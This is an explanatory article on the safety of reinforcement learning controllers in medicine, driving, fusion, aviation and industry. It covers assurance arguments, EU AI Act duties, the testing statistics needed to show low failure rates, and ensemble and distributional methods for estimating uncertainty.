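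The researchers first tried the method in two small grid worlds. In a 7-by-7 grid with no randomness, they kept only about 1% of the agent's experience of leaving the central square, and epistemic uncertainty was high there. In the other grid, a wind pushed the agent towards a cliff with 20% probability at each step. Aleatoric uncertainty fell as the agent neared the goal, because the wind had fewer chances left to blow it over the edge.

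They then applied the method to a simplified version of the AI Clinician's task, with 752 patient states and 25 dose combinations (18,800 pairs). Epistemic uncertainty was high only in states that came up less often. High aleatoric uncertainty means the patient's course is hard to predict, so a doctor should monitor the patient closely, while high epistemic uncertainty means the doctor should give the recommendation little weight.

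This was a proof of concept, and it did not test whether the uncertain recommendations were worse or whether doctors made better decisions with the extra information. The method also cannot detect confounding. If the records include thousands of similar patients but omit the reason for their treatment, the different network settings will tend to give similar outputs, and the agent will report low epistemic uncertainty about a wrong answer.

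### How close sepsis agents are to the bedside

Most of this work still relies on past records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) uses them to study steroid doses. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that their vasopressin rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

The Imperial College London team ran the AI Clinician in "shadow mode", in which off-duty doctors saw its advice on batches of patient data but it did not affect care. The follow-up study, *AI Clinician XP2*, would test whether real-time bedside use is feasible, ahead of a larger randomised trial. It would take place in four intensive care units, with 64 participants including doctors and patients. In early 2026 the trial registry still listed the study as not yet enrolling. Festor and colleagues note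 in their 2021 paper that reinforcement learning systems have already acted on patients without a doctor approving each step, but in rehabilitation, where the risks are easier to control.

### Road driving

Learned driving software is in everyday use in Waymo's cars, which have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes several large neural networks that use cameras, radar, laser scanners and detailed maps to propose a path for the car. The company mentions two uses of reinforcement learning, in training with simulated traffic and in a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path, but the system as a whole is not a reinforcement learning agent.

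The simulation has to be *closed-loop*, which means that the simulated traffic reacts to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, the other vehicles move as they were recorded, even if the simulated car brakes in front of them, so a policy cannot learn the consequences of its actions. A closed-loop simulation lets the policy learn them, but it relies on a model of how drivers react. If the simulated drivers give way more readily than real drivers do, the policy may learn to merge into gaps that are too small.

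Waymo gives examples of situations that are hard to record on the road, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. A police officer directing traffic at a crash presents a different difficulty, because the car has to work out what the officer's hand signals mean in that place.

A wrong decision by a self-driving car can kill passengers or bystanders, and there is little time to correct it. At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), a car travels 30 metres in the second a passenger might need to look up, and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres. The car can stop when it is in trouble, but whether stopping is safe depends on where it is. It can usually pull over on a quiet street, but stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, stationary Waymo cars obstructed traffic.

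Waymo says its safety data show that its cars are already making roads safer. Even if that is true, results for the whole system can't show how much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning.

### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an electrically charged gas, at temperatures hot enough for fusion. DeepMind was the first to use reinforcement learning to control a tokamak's magnetic field, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Princeton Engineering (2024) describes a later policy that learned from past experiments and changed a real machine's settings in time to prevent the plasma's magnetic field lines from tearing.

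In September 2026 the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced PACMAN, a framework for running many learned models together on DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025), the laboratory's own paper, describes five experiments on the real machine. All five support the framework, but only one tested a reinforcement learning policy, which controlled the heating. The others used different methods to predict bursts of energy at the plasma's edge, suppress waves, adjust density and rotation, and steer microwave beams to prevent tearing. The paper also lists two more reinforcement learning controllers among the framework's other experiments.

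The heating policy set the power of the microwaves and of two groups of particle beams, one aimed at the centre of the plasma and the other further out. It had to keep the plasma's pressure on target and create an insulating layer inside the plasma to hold heat in. Every 50 milliseconds it received the current heating settings and readings of temperature and of how the magnetic field twists at different depths. One network classified the state of the insulating layer and selected one of three others, which then set the powers. The policy was trained in a physics simulator called RAPTOR, so its training did not cover any plasma behaviour that the simulator leaves out.

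PACMAN surrounds its models with simple protections. Operators set minimum and maximum commands in advance, as Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) also reports. The software checks for errors such as a temperature that is not above zero, a reading that is too old or a failed calculation of the plasma's shape. If an essential input fails, the controller sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands, the software passes on neither and alerts the operators.

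These checks can catch a broken sensor, but a valid reading from an unfamiliar plasma would pass them. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that sending no command can be more dangerous than sending a bad one, and they suggest adding a planned sequence that shuts the plasma down gradually.

People are too slow to act as the backup in fusion control. In gHale (2026), *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, Rothstein estimates that a focused operator can respond in seconds, while the PACMAN software typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. One of PACMAN's models predicted a tearing instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, which is enough time for ten cycles but not for a person to react. Some instabilities develop in less than a millisecond, which is too fast for PACMAN as well.

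The harm is mostly to equipment. On a research machine, a wrong command may damage components or waste an experiment, which the team can repeat. A power plant's plasma would hold more energy, and a shutdown would do more harm, so success on DIII-D is only a first step towards trusting a policy there.

### Aircraft and spacecraft

A flight policy may control an aircraft's rudder, flaps and engine directly, or choose a route and leave the rest to a conventional autopilot. Ice on the wings, a damaged control surface or a failed sensor could change how the aircraft responds in ways training did not cover. A wrong action can cause a crash within seconds. The aircraft also cannot safely stop in flight, since even circling or landing requires a working controller.

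Krupani and colleagues propose using uncertainty to decide when an unmanned aircraft should switch to a backup. Their agent has several *critics*, networks that each predict a distribution of future rewards. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the differences between the critics' average predictions, and aleatoric uncertainty from the average spread within each critic's prediction. After training, engineers calculate the mean and standard deviation of both estimates on the stored training data. In flight, an estimate more than, say, one standard deviation above its mean would trigger a contingency plan or notify the operator.

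Operators need to choose the threshold carefully. If the estimates followed a bell curve, a threshold of one standard deviation above the mean would flag about 16% of ordinary training cases, causing a great many interruptions. Operators can set a different limit, and Krupani and colleagues call for more studies.

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, announced in 2024 that machine-learning agents had flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board during the trial and could take over.

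Many spacecraft can turn their solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions between manoeuvres, but waiting during a docking or landing may cause a collision. Operators on Earth may be too far away to intervene in time, since a radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive. Repairs are rarely possible. Simulators may also model inaccurately how fuel moves in a tank without gravity or how much force a worn thruster produces. In 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used a reinforcement learning policy to move a small free-flying robot inside the International Space Station, where an error was much less dangerous than during a docking.

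### Power grids and process plants

A policy for a power grid might open and close switches, or change the output of generators and batteries. Supply has to match demand continuously. When protective equipment disconnects an overloaded line, the current moves to other lines, which may then overload too. This cascade can spread faster than a human operator can respond. The operator can cut off some customers to protect the rest, but those customers then suffer the harm the system is supposed to prevent. Engineers can usually restore supply in hours or days, but that is too late for someone who depends on medical equipment at home.

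The number of possible failures on a power grid makes training difficult. An agent may have trained on the loss of each line separately but never on the loss of two lines during a heatwave. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions called *Learning to Run a Power Network*, in which reinforcement learning agents manage simulated grids. Good results in these competitions depend on how well the simulator represents rare combinations of faults.

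In a chemical plant or refinery, a policy may adjust valves, temperatures and flow rates. A fouled pipe or a new raw material can change how the process responds. The worst outcome is an explosion or a toxic release, but many faults take minutes or hours to develop. Plants also commonly have an emergency shutdown system that doesn't depend on the policy, though using it is expensive and restarting a plant has hazards of its own.

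At least one such plant has put reinforcement learning into regular service. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a reinforcement learning controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and in 2023 Yokogawa announced that the plant had adopted it permanently. Errors are easier to correct in a slow process with an independent shutdown system, so this success is weak evidence about faster systems that have no safe way to stop.

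### How the settings compare

An error can be fatal in most of these settings, so they differ less in severity than in how much time people have to respond and whether stopping is safe.

| Setting | Worst likely harm | Can anyone undo it? | Time to react | Safe stop | How far reinforcement learning has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | Death, stroke or organ failure | Often not | Usually hours | No, because the patient still needs treatment | Past records and a shadow-mode trial |
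| Road driving | Death of passengers or bystanders | No | Seconds or less | Depends on where the car stops | In service as part of Waymo's larger system |
| Fusion plasma | Damage to the machine | A lost experiment, yes; damage needs repair | Milliseconds | Gradual shutdown, if there is time | Trials on real research machines |
| Aircraft | Crash | No | Seconds | No, because landing needs a working controller | Trials with safety pilots on board |
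| Spacecraft | Loss of the craft or crew | Rarely | Seconds in a docking, often hours otherwise | Waiting, except during a docking or landing | Trial inside the space station |
| Power grid | Widespread blackout | Mostly, within hours or days | Seconds to minutes | No, because cutting supply is itself harmful | Competitions in simulation |
| Process plant | Explosion or toxic release | No | Often minutes to hours | Usually an emergency shutdown | In service at a chemical plant |

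## What counts as trustworthy behaviour, and how to show it

"Trustworthy" is too vague a standard for deciding whether a learned controller is ready for service. A usable requirement has a measurable quantity and a threshold that the controller could fail to meet. The right threshold depends on the setting. The example here is an invented one, a driverless cart that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk.

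A reinforcement learning policy sets the cart's steering and speed ten times a second. Its *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which it may act, is a dry and level floor, normal lighting, loads of up to 500 kilograms and speeds of up to 2 metres per second. Its fallback is to brake to a standstill and call an attendant.

### Six requirements for a warehouse cart

| Requirement | Measure | Sample target |
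|---|---|---|
| Performs well inside the operating domain | Deliveries completed on time; injuries per operating hour | At least 98%; fewer than one injury per million hours |
| Recognises the edge of the domain | Share of out-of-domain tests in which an alarm comes before any contact | At least 95% for each condition, such as a wet floor or an overload |
| Responds within a fixed limit | Distance from the alarm to a standstill | At most 1.5 metres in every test |
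| Does not stop needlessly | Stops for which an engineer can find no cause | At most one per cart in an eight-hour shift |
| Behaves predictably | Spread of results when the same test runs 100 times | All stopping points within 10 centimetres of each other |
| Leaves a record | Share of stops and contacts that an engineer can reconstruct from the log | All of them |

The cart has to meet the stopping limit outside its operating domain, where it most needs its fallback. Suppose its full speed is 2 metres per second and the software and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, during which it travels 0.4 metres. If it slows by 2 metres per second every second on a dry floor, it travels another 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre before stopping. The total is 1.4 metres, so it passes. On a wet floor that halves the braking, it needs 2.4 metres and fails. Capping the speed at 1.5 metres per second would cut the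 wet-floor distance to about 1.4 metres.

The fourth requirement rules out a cart that never leaves its charging bay, which would hurt nobody and never miss an alarm. It is hard to meet because the policy makes 288,000 decisions in a shift, and even a very small chance of a false alarm at each one would break the limit.

For a learned controller, predictability also depends on whether training produces the same behaviour each time. Training usually involves random choices, so running the same code twice can produce two different policies. A good test result for one policy therefore doesn't automatically apply to another trained the same way.

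### Why average reward cannot establish these

Developers usually report a policy's average return, which can be identical for a harmless policy and a dangerous one. Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a paper from the SafeAI workshop in 2023, trained a simulated warehouse vehicle with a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, −100 for hitting an obstacle and −10 for running out of time. Under that scheme, consider two hypothetical policies:

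- Policy A reaches the goal in 90% of runs and runs out of time in the other 10%. Its average is 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 10 = 89.
- Policy B reaches the goal in 94.5% of runs and crashes in the other 5.5%. Its average is 0.945 × 100 − 0.055 × 100 = 89.

In a thousand runs, A is late 100 times and B crashes 55 times. B even completes more deliveries.

A larger penalty for crashing does not solve the problem. With a penalty of 1,000, B's average falls to 39.5, but a third policy that succeeds in 99% of runs and crashes in 1% also averages 89. Under any finite penalty, enough successful deliveries can make up for a crash. Engineers should therefore count crashes separately, with their own limit, and report results for each hazardous condition as well as overall.

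### What researchers mean by trustworthy

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines trustworthiness as three properties. *Robustness* means performing well despite disturbances, such as sensor errors, weak motors or physics that differ from the simulator's. *Safety* means keeping harmful outcomes within set limits. *Generalisation* means coping with situations that were not in the training, such as a new city or season for a self-driving car.

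Robustness has a precise form. If *J*(π, *U*) is the expected return of policy π under disturbance *U*, the aim is to find

max over π of [min over *U* of *J*(π, *U*)],

which is the policy whose worst case is best. Suppose one policy scores 95 on a dry floor and 40 on a wet one, while another scores 85 and 75. The second is the more robust, although the first does better on a dry floor. The answer depends on which disturbances the designer includes. If nobody thought of wet floors, the first policy wins.

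Safety is often still defined by an average. In the *constrained Markov decision process*, a common formulation, the agent maximises its return while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold. A policy can meet that limit even if a few of its runs are terrible, because many harmless runs bring the average down.

Xu and colleagues also expect the goals to conflict with ordinary performance, since a safer agent may avoid rewarding but risky states and a more robust one may react less sharply. They note that existing mathematical guarantees often cover only narrow properties, such as a policy choosing the same action after a small change to its input, even though that action may be wrong.

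These three properties describe a policy in a stated set of environments, but a safety engineer has to judge a whole machine in a particular building. That includes the machine's brakes, its attendants and the chance that the description of the building is wrong.

### What safety engineers ask for

Safety engineers ask for an *assurance argument*, a structured case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It starts from a claim, such as "the remaining risk of hitting an obstacle is low enough", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on a test result, an analysis or a stated assumption. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation.

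The diagram lets a critic challenge each link in the argument. In their SafeAI paper, Eilers and colleagues describe possible *defeaters*, facts that would undermine the argument. The description of the operating environment may be incomplete, the cameras may perform worse than assumed, the tests may have missed rare cases, or there may be a cause of failure that nobody listed. Confidence in the argument grows as engineers rule out defeaters or show that they do not matter.

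The researchers illustrate the process with simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid that contains an unfamiliar obstacle. Without a monitor, the average chance of missing the hazard was 4.2%. A monitor based on disagreement between agents cut it to 0.39%, and an improved monitor cut it to 0.25%. If the safety claim required less than 0.3%, only the improved monitor would meet it, but the researchers introduced that limit as an example alongside their results. They also assumed that the agent avoided the obstacle whenever the monitor raised an alarm, which an engineer would have to test. The false alarm rate was still about 11%. At that rate per decision, the warehouse cart would raise roughly one false alarm every second.

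Schmoeller Roza and colleagues show why a monitor can support only part of the argument. They trained their vehicle among blue and dark red obstacles, then ran it for about 70 episodes among green ones of different shapes. Uncertainty was high in some crashes but not in others. The vehicle may have had too little training, the monitor may have been inaccurate, or the vehicle may simply have hit a wall. Anyone writing a safety case would need to separate these causes before claiming how well the monitor works.

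They recommend starting with a precise operating domain. They also favour SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), an approach to vehicle safety. Traditional standards concentrate on faults, such as a broken sensor, whereas SOTIF addresses hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, which is how learned policies usually fail.

### A worked example from the University of York

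Guidance for building such an argument comes from Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Their method, AMLAS-RL, adapts the University of York's earlier guidance for supervised learning, and it has six stages:

1. Define the operating domain and the safety requirements for the learned component.
2. Translate these into requirements that the developers can build and test against.
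3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and a separate verification.
4. Train candidate policies and pick the best.
5. Have an independent team verify that policy.
6. Integrate it into the full system, test it there and log its errors.

Each stage produces its own part of the assurance argument, and the team returns to an earlier stage after a failure. The developers never see the verification plan, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

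The researchers demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In their 1,000 random trials, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.9 steps in the unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle 7.6% of the time. They counted all three requirements as met.

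The independent team then ran 500 random trials, which gave similar results. It also ran 250 harder trials that began close to the obstacle, in which the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. The researchers concluded that the team should return to stage 3. Xu and colleagues explain that random tests understate the risk because they rarely produce the events that lead to catastrophe.

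The example also shows how easily a test can fail to show whether a requirement is met. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so it does not establish a rate of at least 60%. The 57.6% result, from only 250 trials, does not establish a rate below 60% either. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests measured an average. If 80% of missions spent 5 steps in the zones and 20% spent 60, the average would be 16, but one mission in five would exceed the limit by 40 steps.

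The independent team also planned to check the requirements mathematically, using a simplified model of the vehicle built from 5,000 further trials. The published formulas swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably an error in the write-up, but it is a good reason to have a second person check the requirements as well as the policy.

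### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* text, the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must test a system before release against metrics and probability thresholds they defined beforehand.

A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Its instructions must declare its accuracy. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve a backup or fail-safe plan. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people overseeing the system must be able to notice anomalies, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be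 able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The system must also keep automatic logs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

These duties overlap with the cart's six requirements but let the provider set every number. None of the four articles explicitly requires a system to recognise an unfamiliar situation by itself, or limits needless stops. Article 14 relies on people to notice anomalies, which helps little when a tokamak or a fast-moving vehicle fails within a second.

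Legal and technical researchers have found other weaknesses. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the robustness rules. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that lead people to rely too much on a system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and errors is not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what. The cart's log should therefore also record who received each alarm and what they did next.

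The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the main reason for the Annex III delay was that the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

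The warehouse cart would come under different rules, because the same regulation moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Aircraft also stay under their own law and authorities, chiefly the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

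### From simulation to service

Evidence for release normally builds up in stages, each with more realism and more to lose.

In simulation, engineers can cause faults on purpose. For the cart, they might wet the floor, smear the camera lens, jam a wheel, shift the load or delay the sensor readings. They can also test faults in pairs. Ten faults make 45 pairs, or 1,125 combinations if each fault has five levels of severity. Running each combination from 100 starting positions takes 112,500 runs, or 3,750 hours of simulated driving at two minutes a run. To check that the simulated wet floor behaves like a real one, engineers can repeat a sample of the runs at low speed with a real cart and a dummy.

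Next, the policy runs in shadow mode, as the AI Clinician did, and engineers compare the actions it proposes with those the existing controller takes. This shows where the two disagree and how often the policy would raise false alarms in a real warehouse. Like a replay of recorded traffic, shadow mode can't show where the policy's own mistakes would lead, because the existing controller still chooses the actions.

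A limited release fills that gap. One cart might run at walking pace, in an aisle closed to pedestrians, with an attendant beside it. The engineers should count each time the attendant steps in to prevent a collision as a failure of the policy. Otherwise, the attendant's skill will make the policy look safer than it is. They should also write down in advance what result would justify adding carts and what result would end the trial.

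Monitoring continues after full release because the warehouse changes. A new floor coating or a different kind of pallet can take the cart outside its operating domain even if no one has changed the software.

### The rule of three

The cart's hardest target is fewer than one injury per million hours. Suppose injuries occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

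P(no injuries) = exp(−λ*T*).

To rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so λ*T* must be at least ln 20, or about 3. After *T* hours without a failure, the highest rate still consistent with the record is therefore about 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Setting 3/*T* to one in a million gives

*T* ≈ 3 million failure-free hours.

One cart would need to run continuously for about 342 years to reach 3 million hours, and a fleet of 100 would need nearly three and a half years. A single injury in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Even a system whose true injury rate is half the permitted one has only about a 22% chance, exp(−1.5), of completing 3 million hours without an injury.

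Other methods need less testing, but each adds an assumption. Suppose the only serious hazard is a person stepping out in front of the cart, which happens once in 1,000 hours. A failure rate of one in 1,000 such encounters would then be acceptable, and by the same rule, 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would show that the cart does better. This works if the staged encounters resemble the real ones, if the estimate of once in 1,000 hours is right and if no other hazard matters.

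An independent safeguard also reduces the amount of testing needed. If a separate bumper switch prevents 99% of the injuries the policy would otherwise cause, testing only has to show that the policy makes fewer than one dangerous error per 10,000 hours, which takes about 30,000 error-free hours. Showing that the switch is 99% effective takes about 300 more trials without a failure. This reduction is lost if the same condition defeats both the policy and the safeguard, such as a wet floor that causes the policy to make errors and also stops the brakes from working.

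### After a software update

The 3 million hours apply to one version of the software in one set of conditions. Retraining can change a neural network's response in any situation, including those it used to handle well, so the old policy's safety record does not necessarily apply to the new one. If the company retrains the policy every month, a fleet of 100 carts gathers about 73,000 hours on each version. A month without injuries can show only that the rate is below 3/73,000, or about 41 injuries per million hours. Warehouse testing alone therefore cannot show that a policy retrained this often meets the target.

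Regulators also treat some updates as new systems. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system on the EU market before the new dates is largely exempt from the duties, but a significant change to its design ends the exemption. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets a medical device manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended updates, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time.

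Engineers can reuse some of their earlier safety work when the policy changes. They can rerun the whole set of simulated faults overnight, run the new version on months of logged sensor readings, and examine every case in which it would act differently from the old one. These checks can find cases where the new policy is worse, but they cannot prove that none remain. Earlier test results for the brakes, the bumper switch and a fixed speed cap remain valid as long as the update does not change those parts or their working conditions, which is a reason to base the strictest safety claims on them.

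## How to estimate what the agent does not know

To recognise the edge of its operating domain, the warehouse cart needs a number that rises when its training no longer covers the situation. No sensor measures this, so engineers have to estimate it from what the agent has learned. One way is to train several models and measure how much their answers differ, since with enough relevant data they would agree. The other is to measure how far the current situation is from the training data.

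### Ensembles of value functions

A *value function* estimates the return an agent will get if it takes a given action and then carries on as usual. Many agents use a network that outputs one value per action, and they take the action with the highest. During training, the network moves each value towards a target,

target = reward received + γ × (highest value in the next state),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

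To build an ensemble, engineers train several such networks from different random starting points and on different samples of the agent's experience. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used an ensemble of ten and gave each member a 50% chance of learning from each stored experience.

For a pole leaning 2 degrees, three ensemble members might value a push to the right at 409, 410 and 414, with a standard deviation of about 2. For a pole leaning 10 degrees, they might give 150, 320 and 460, with a standard deviation of about 127. All three have learned from thousands of 2-degree leans, but they extrapolate differently to 10 degrees. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a review of these methods, explains that networks with different starting points tend to reach distinct solutions that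 all fit the training data. Ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns.

Five separate networks need about five times the computation and memory of one. Designers can reduce this by letting the networks share their early layers and differ only in their outputs. When Carrasco-Davis and colleagues did this for the game Pong, the time per training iteration rose from 18.5 to 20.7 seconds on a graphics processor, and from 17.8 to 28.4 seconds on an ordinary processor. But networks can share too much. In BatchEnsemble, they differ only by small adjustments to shared parameters. Zamyatin and colleagues (2026), as reported by Gillis and Trappenberg, found that these networks computed nearly the same function and were poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

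A value ensemble also responds only to what affects the reward. If a wet floor lengthens the cart's stopping distance but the reward counts only deliveries, the members' value estimates may still agree even though the danger has increased.

### Ensembles of dynamics models

An ensemble of dynamics models avoids that problem because its members predict the next state instead of the reward. Each member usually outputs a mean and a variance for each reading. Gillis and Trappenberg give the standard way to combine them:

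total variance = (average of the members' variances) + (variance of the members' means).

The average of the members' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. If three members predict that the pole will lean 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 degrees after the next push, each with a variance of 0.04, the aleatoric part is 0.04 and the epistemic part is about 0.007. If they predict 6, 8 and 10 degrees with the same variance, the epistemic part rises to about 2.7.

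The agent can calculate this for a sequence of actions before taking any of them, as cautious planners do. A planner that tries 500 sequences of 20 steps with five models must make 50,000 predictions for every decision. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used ensembles of five, seven or ten networks and found no appreciable improvement beyond ten.

Disagreement about the next state is not always relevant to safety. Ensemble members may disagree about a reading that has no bearing on any hazard, and this can outweigh a small but important disagreement about the distance to a wall. They may also agree when the physics has changed but their inputs do not show it, as on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

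### Networks that predict a range of returns

An ordinary value network gives a guaranteed return of 5 the same value as a 50/50 chance of 0 or 10. A *distributional* network can distinguish the two because it outputs several quantiles of the return. It learns each quantile through a lopsided penalty. For the 10% quantile, the penalty for an estimate that is too high is nine times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount. Training therefore lowers the estimate until only about a tenth of returns fall below it.

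The spread of the quantiles can show how much the return depends on chance when the state is familiar. In an unfamiliar state, training has not constrained the quantiles, so they may be far apart or close together regardless of how random the return is. The spread from a single network therefore mixes randomness in the return with the agent's lack of knowledge.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed separating the two with an ensemble of distributional networks. Their split is the one behind Festor and colleagues' sepsis estimates: epistemic uncertainty is the average, over quantiles, of the variance between members, and aleatoric uncertainty is the variance, over quantiles, of the members' average. They proved that the two parts add up to the total variance of all the predictions. With two members and two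 quantiles, it works like this:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Total variance | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In the top row, the members agree on both quantiles, so the epistemic part is 0. The averages are 0 and 10, each 5 from the mean, so the aleatoric part is 5² = 25. In the bottom row, the members predict 10 and 0 for each quantile, so the epistemic part is the variance of those predictions, 25. Both averages are 5, so the aleatoric part is 0.

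An agent that looked only at the mean and total variance would treat the two cases alike. If a return of 0 means a dropped pallet, the top row shows a risk that more data will not reduce, so the cart should look for a safer action. In the bottom row, each member predicts a different outcome with certainty, and they cannot both be right. More data could resolve the disagreement, and until then the cart has good reason to call the attendant.

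The epistemic figure of 25 is calculated as if the two members were the only plausible networks. In practice they are a sample, and a sample of two tends to understate the spread of its population. For two networks, Clements and colleagues therefore use half the average squared difference, which is ½ × 10² = 50 in the bottom row. They estimate the aleatoric part with the covariance between the two networks' quantiles, which includes only the spread that both networks predict.

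A test of these estimates used a grid of 2 by 5 cells next to a cliff. The agent lost a point at each step and earned 10 for reaching the goal. On the ledge, a gust of wind had a 5% chance of knocking it off. The path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, and a longer path always returned 4. Two risk-averse agents subtracted half the estimated aleatoric standard deviation from each action's value. One based its estimate on the variance of the learned quantiles, which is biased, and the other used the unbiased covariance.

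Both agents learned to take the safe path, but the one with the biased estimate took longer to find it and fell more often. It overestimated the role of chance, probably because its early ignorance of the safe path made that path look risky too. This is an early result from a ten-cell grid and concerns falls during training, but it shows how mistaking ignorance for chance can cause accidents.

In larger problems, the agent learns from one-step targets, which include its own estimate of the next state's value. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that the epistemic estimate then measures uncertainty about the target, not about the whole return.

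### Checking predicted ranges against real outcomes

Developers can use a simulator to test whether the predicted ranges are right. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested the predictions of 33 agents, covering three types of distributional network and three simplified Atari games. Prasad looked for states in which the network predicted a risk trade-off, with one action better in bad cases and the other better in good ones, then restarted the game from each state 2,000 times per action and compared the actual returns with the prediction.

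In the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the real returns contradicted 40% to 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and network type. The audit could not confirm a single predicted trade-off in any of the 33 agents. In Breakout, a fifth of the strongest predictions came from states where the agent had already lost the ball. In these states, all 2,000 restarts ended with the same return, but the network predicted a wide range of returns.

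The same audit confirmed 97% of predictions in a game designed to make the agent choose between a sure reward and a visible gamble with the same average payoff. The networks can therefore learn about risk when it is obvious and differs between actions. The Atari-style games contained little risk of that kind, so the audit mostly reveals false warnings and is weak evidence about how often such networks fail to detect real dangers.

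False warnings still affect decisions. In Breakout states where one action was safer, following one network type's predictions picked that action 81% of the time, compared with 44% when ignoring risk. In Seaquest, following the predictions picked the safer action only 34% of the time, compared with 63% when ignoring risk. These figures come from only 27 Breakout states and 35 Seaquest states, but Prasad found no way to tell from the network alone whether its predictions would help or hurt in a given game. Using an ensemble of five networks reduced the share of warnings that were refuted from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest.

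In Prasad's first attempt at the audit, copying the saved game also copied its random number generator, so every restart produced the same future and all the predicted risk looked false. This mistake is easy to repeat, so engineers who check an estimate this way need to give each restart a new random seed.

### Dropout and other single-network methods

*Dropout* is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty with a single trained network by leaving dropout on after training, running the same input through the network many times and measuring the spread of the outputs.

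A weakness of dropout is that the spread of its predictions depends partly on settings the designer chooses, such as the dropout rate. Suppose ten units each contribute 1 to a predicted return of 10. If dropout switches off each unit 10% of the time, and the network scales up the rest to compensate, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 1.05. At a rate of 50%, the standard deviation is about 3.16. Neither figure depends on how many examples the network learned from. Gillis and Trappenberg add that dropout explores variations on a single solution, so it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

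Other single-network methods measure distance from the training data. In *deep kernel learning*, a network converts the state into a short list of features, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process compares them with a set of learned reference points. The estimated uncertainty grows as the features get farther from those points. The version that Charpentier and colleagues tested does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

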